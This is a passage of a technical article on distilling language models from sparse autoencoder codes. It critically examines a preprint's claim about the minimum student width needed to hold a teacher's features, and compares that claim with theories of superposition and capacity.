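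Better reconstruction wouldn't help with this, since the raw activation has the same limitation. That limitation may partly explain why Liu's substitute models got worse at predicting text as their internal states improved. An ordinary next-token or output-probability loss is the simplest way to train the later layers.

A provider could reduce the gap by publishing codes for more layers. *Qwen-Scope* has a separate dictionary for each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B, each with about 82,000 latents, of which either 50 or 100 are active at a time. With 50 active latents and 33 bits for each index-value pair, the codes for all 64 layers would take 13.2 kilobytes per token, compared with 10.2 for the raw activation from one layer and 655 for the raw activations from all of them. These codes would give an outsider a rough description of the whole calculation at each token.

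Sparse codes from every layer would show the model's intermediate results but not the operations that connect them. *Gemma Scope 2* also includes transcoders, which approximate the operations of the MLPs. A provider that published transcoder weights for a closed model would give outsiders an approximate copy of some of its computation, which would disclose much more than any sparse code.

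## Can a narrow student hold the teacher's features?

A small student's hidden state is usually narrower than its teacher's, meaning it has fewer numbers. If it is too narrow to represent all the features in the teacher's sparse code, the student can't learn the whole code however long it trains. In *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, a preprint from April 2026, Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka argue that this happens and give a formula for how many features a student can hold. If they are right, it may be better to train a small student on only some of the latents.

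### The minimum-width claim

How many features superposition can fit into a layer depends on how rarely they are active. Sarkar and Deka define the sparsity α as the probability that a feature is inactive on a given token. They take the number of features per dimension from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from a small number of measurements:

g(α) = 1 / ((1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α)))

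A student of width d_S can then hold about d_S × g(α) features. The argument has three assumptions: the teacher's features are sparse, the student gives its capacity to the most important features first, and the width of its hidden state is the main limit on what it can learn. The student's loss then has a floor, which is the total importance of the features that don't fit:

L* = Σ_{i > d_S g(α)} Iᵢ E[xᵢ²]

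Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, counting from the most important, and E[xᵢ²] is its average squared value. Suppose ten features have importances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, and each is active 10% of the time. Then g is 4.3, so a student with one dimension can hold the four most important features. The other six make up 29% of the total importance, so 29% of the loss remains if all ten features have the same average squared value.

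Sarkar and Deka applied the formula to Pythia-410M, using the autoencoders mentioned earlier. At layer 12, 28,665 latents were live (active on more than one token in 100,000), with an average of 218.3 active per token. The sparsity is therefore 1 − 218.3/28,665 = 0.9924, and g is about 27. A student would need a width of about 1,065, which they call the critical width, to hold every feature. A student of width 128 could hold 3,446 features and would have to drop the other 25,219.

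### Experiments with toy models and Pythia

Sarkar and Deka first tested the formula on Elhage and colleagues' toy network, in 48 configurations with 10 to 40 features and teachers of 3 to 10 dimensions. Predicted and actual floors correlated at 0.93. The formula was most accurate at a sparsity of 0.99, but that was an easy test because it predicts a floor there only for a one-dimensional student with 40 features. They also describe its predictions as an upper bound on the floor, while their theorem presents the same quantity as a lower bound. If it is an upper bound, students may do better than the formula predicts, so it isn't a hard limit.

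They then distilled Pythia-410M into five students of different widths, each with the teacher's 24 layers. The students learned from the teacher's output probabilities, not sparse codes. The measured floor is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher at the end of training, in nats (units based on the natural logarithm) per token. The last column is the number of training tokens, roughly 492 million, divided by the number of parameters.

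| Width | Parameters | Features that fit | Predicted loss from dropped features | Measured floor (nats) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18M | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 | 27 |
| 256 | 45M | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 | 11 |
| 512 | 127M | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 | 3.9 |
| 768 | 247M | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 | 2.0 |
| 1,024 | 405M | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 | 1.2 |

The predicted losses are in the autoencoder's units, so only their pattern can be compared with the measured floors. Both columns fall as width increases, but almost any theory would predict that larger students do better. The widest student has about 23 times as many parameters as the narrowest, so the experiment can't separate a shortage of dimensions from a shortage of parameters.

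### A floor that training could explain

The formula predicts almost no loss at width 1,024, but the student of that width had a floor of 0.586 nats. Sarkar and Deka treat this 0.586 as an architectural baseline that applies at every width and attribute the rest of each floor to dropped features. Under this assumption, dropped features account for 56% of the floor at width 128.

But the widest student has the same width and depth as the teacher, so copying the teacher's weights into it would reduce the divergence to zero. The 0.586 therefore can't be a limit of representation or architecture, and probably reflects training. This student had only 1.2 tokens per parameter, while *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb of about 20 for efficient use of compute. Even the narrowest student, which had the most data for its size, improved by 2.8%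 after another 10,000 training steps. Subtracting 0.586 from every floor assumes that insufficient training raised all five floors by the same amount, which is unlikely.

Five points also fit several explanations. Sarkar and Deka multiply the predicted losses by a constant, add a baseline, and obtain an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.993. They also fit a power law to the same floors, with an R² of 0.998:

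floor = 11.6 × d_S^(−0.47) + 0.13

Width accounts for about 0.1% of the widest student's floor under the feature-dropping fit, but 77% under the power law.

Work on another distillation method shows how a training restriction can look like a limit on the student. In *Train What You Deploy*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a method that builds a student from compressed copies of its teacher's weights. They used it to compress Llama 3.2 3B to half the width and about half the parameters. The student averaged 63.04% on nine tasks after 10 billion tokens and didn't improve with more training. A separate run of 50 billion tokens reached only 62.86%.

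The method could adjust only part of each MLP weight matrix. Training the whole matrix brought a student of the same size to 65.40% after 10 billion tokens. After a short round of fine-tuning, its average matched the teacher's (66.21% against 66.18%), although it still did worse on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. These are single runs, and the student started from the teacher's weights, which an outsider wouldn't have for a closed model. Even so, the student's width did not cause the first plateau, but it might explain the remaining MMLU gap.

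### Problems with counting features

As α approaches zero, the logarithm in the formula also approaches zero, so g grows without limit. Sarkar and Deka instead state that g equals 1 when α is zero, meaning that every feature is always active and needs its own dimension. The formula never gives fewer than about 2.7 features per dimension. At a sparsity of 0.5, it gives 2.9 features per dimension, half of them active, so the layer would have to store about 1.4 independent values in each dimension. The formula makes sense only for much sparser features, such as Pythia's.

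Multiplying out the formula shows what determines the critical width:

critical width = L0 × ln(F/L0)

F is the number of live latents. Since L0 depends on the sparsity penalty, the researcher's choice of penalty largely decides how wide a student needs to be. The table applies the formula to other values:

| Case | L0 | Live latents | Critical width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 12, as measured | 218.3 | 28,665 | 1,065 |
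| Sparser codes | 100 | 28,665 | 566 |
| Much sparser codes | 50 | 28,665 | 318 |
| Four times as many live latents | 218.3 | 114,660 | 1,367 |
| Layer 8, measurement table | 234.9 | 31,006 | 1,147 |
| Layer 8, description of training | 7,400 | 31,006 | 10,600 |

The last two rows use conflicting figures that the preprint gives for the same layer. Sarkar and Deka say the critical width is robust to the choice of layer, but this holds only if the lower figure is correct. Their formula also implies that even the teacher is too narrow for its own features. At width 1,024 it should hold only 27,568 features, but the autoencoder found 28,665 live latents in its activations.

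The number of features a layer can hold also depends on how the rest of the network reads them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of reading them. When k of F features are active, a width proportional to k × log(F/k) is enough to recover them by searching for the sparsest combination that explains the hidden state. Recovering them with a single linear map that works for every combination requires a width that grows nearly as fast as k². Sarkar and Deka's critical width follows the k × log(F/k) pattern. The result behind that pattern shows that such a width is enough under suitable conditions, but it doesn't show that a narrower layer must fail. It also assumes a sparse search, which a transformer's later layers don't carry out.

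*The Ball and the Box* (2026) shows that when few features are active relative to a layer's width, the number of features the layer can hold grows exponentially with the width divided by the number of active features. The exponent depends on the accuracy criterion and the layer's bias. For layers that detect combinations of features, one choice of bias reduces this capacity to its fourth root, which would cut 100 million features to 100.

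Computing features takes more neurons than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of problems, a network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Reducing n from 1,024 to 128 lowers this limit about 45-fold, whereas the capacity Sarkar and Deka describe falls only eightfold. Shi and colleagues point out that the limit, which the paper applies to distillation, holds for networks that must be able to perform every task in a family. A student has to copy only one teacher, which may take far fewer neurons.

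### Do narrow models drop features or blur them?

Sarkar and Deka's argument holds only if the student keeps its most important features and drops the rest completely. They cite work by Scherlis and colleagues on a simple model with independent features. Shi and colleagues explain that this model does drop the least important features, but that features of intermediate importance can share dimensions. A language model might therefore retain many of its less important features in a less precise form.

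Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that language models keep all their features and let them overlap. In their toy model, this makes the loss due to limited width fall in proportion to 1/width. They found a similar relationship in four families of language models, including Pythia, with that part of the loss falling in proportion to 1/width^0.91. Their evidence comes from the output layer, with each token treated as a feature, so it doesn't show how the middle layers store abstract features.

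Sarkar and Deka's data don't show which of these accounts is right. A straight line in 1/width, fitted to their five floors, has an R² of 0.98, nearly as high as that of the fit based on dropped features. Both fits have two adjustable constants.

Their tests of what the students still represent don't settle the matter either. Sarkar and Deka trained linear probes on layer-12 states, averaged over each passage, to recognise six broad properties:

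| Property | Teacher (%) | Student of width 128 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is a question | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| Is in French | 99.4 | 98.9 |
| Contains code | 84.0 | 86.9 |
| Is about sports | 96.5 | 94.1 |
| Is legal text | 97.8 | 97.4 |
| Is medical text | 97.6 | 97.1 |

The paper concludes that the narrow student kept the broad concepts and lost thousands of finer features. But a student that kept every feature less precisely could get the same scores. Averaging activations over a passage also makes its topic easy to detect. The comparison doesn't include an untrained student.

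Probes for individual latents would be more informative, and Sarkar and Deka suggest them as future work. If narrow students drop features, probe accuracy should be high for the most important latents and fall abruptly below some level of importance. If students blur features instead, accuracy should decline gradually. No published reply to the preprint seems to have tested this.

### Choosing latents for a small student

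A narrow student can hold a feature and still do badly on a loss that uses a linear head. Shi and colleagues give an example with two features stored in opposite directions along one dimension, so that the hidden state is the first value minus the second. If each feature is active 1% of the time with a value of 1, the best linear prediction explains only half the variance of each. A ReLU can recover the first feature from positive states and the second from negative states, which explains 99% of the variance and fails only when both are active.

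A student's width limits how well a linear head can minimize the squared-error loss L_code. If all 28,665 live latents were uncorrelated and equally variable, a linear head on a student of width 128 could explain at most 128/28,665, or 0.4%, of their variance. For the 3,446 latents that supposedly fit, the limit would be 3.7%. Real latents vary very unequally, so a head could do better by concentrating on the latents that vary most. A classification loss on the support may suit a narrow student better because the head only has to rank active latents above inactive ones.

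Training on fewer latents would also save parameters. A head for 28,665 latents adds about 3.7 million weights to a student of width 128, which has 18 million parameters. A head for 3,446 latents adds 0.44 million.

Some theory supports choosing targets to suit the student. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) analyses distillation for a simple classification problem and finds that a low-capacity student can learn only the part of the teacher's knowledge that it can represent. It recommends training examples that expose that part. The same reasoning could apply to choosing latents, although the analysis is about choosing examples.

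The distiller would still need a way to rank the latents. Sarkar and Deka measure importance by average squared activation, which anyone with the codes (exposure level 3) can compute. But it favours latents that activate strongly or often, whether or not the teacher relies on them. In the earlier example with French and Portuguese articles, it would rank latents for language far above those for grammatical gender, although the teacher needs both to choose the right word. CoCoMix's attribution scores avoid this problem but require the teacher's gradients. CoCoMix also selects latents separately for each token, so its head still has to cover the whole dictionary.

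A distiller could instead freeze the student, train a head to predict the latents from its hidden states, and keep only the latents that the head predicts reasonably well. That would remove targets the student can't represent, but it would also remove features the student could learn but hasn't yet.

Any fixed subset of latents chosen by importance would probably leave out rare ones, even if they are useful. If narrow models represent features imprecisely instead of dropping them, removing those latents from the target would discard information the student could have used. No published experiment seems to have compared training the same narrow student on a full sparse code with training it on a selected subset.

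The student's outputs still need training even when the target is smaller. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B (width 896) collapsed when it learned only from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B (width 1,536). Liu's substitute models deteriorated similarly.

Busbridge and colleagues distilled models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters using output probabilities, and found that past some point, a better teacher can produce a worse student. They attribute this capacity gap to differences in what the models can represent and how well they can learn, not just in size. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) notes similar findings for students trained on written reasoning, but questions how much the gap matters in practice. Sparse codes from a frontier model might be harder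 for a small student to predict than GPT-2's were, even with the same number of active latents.
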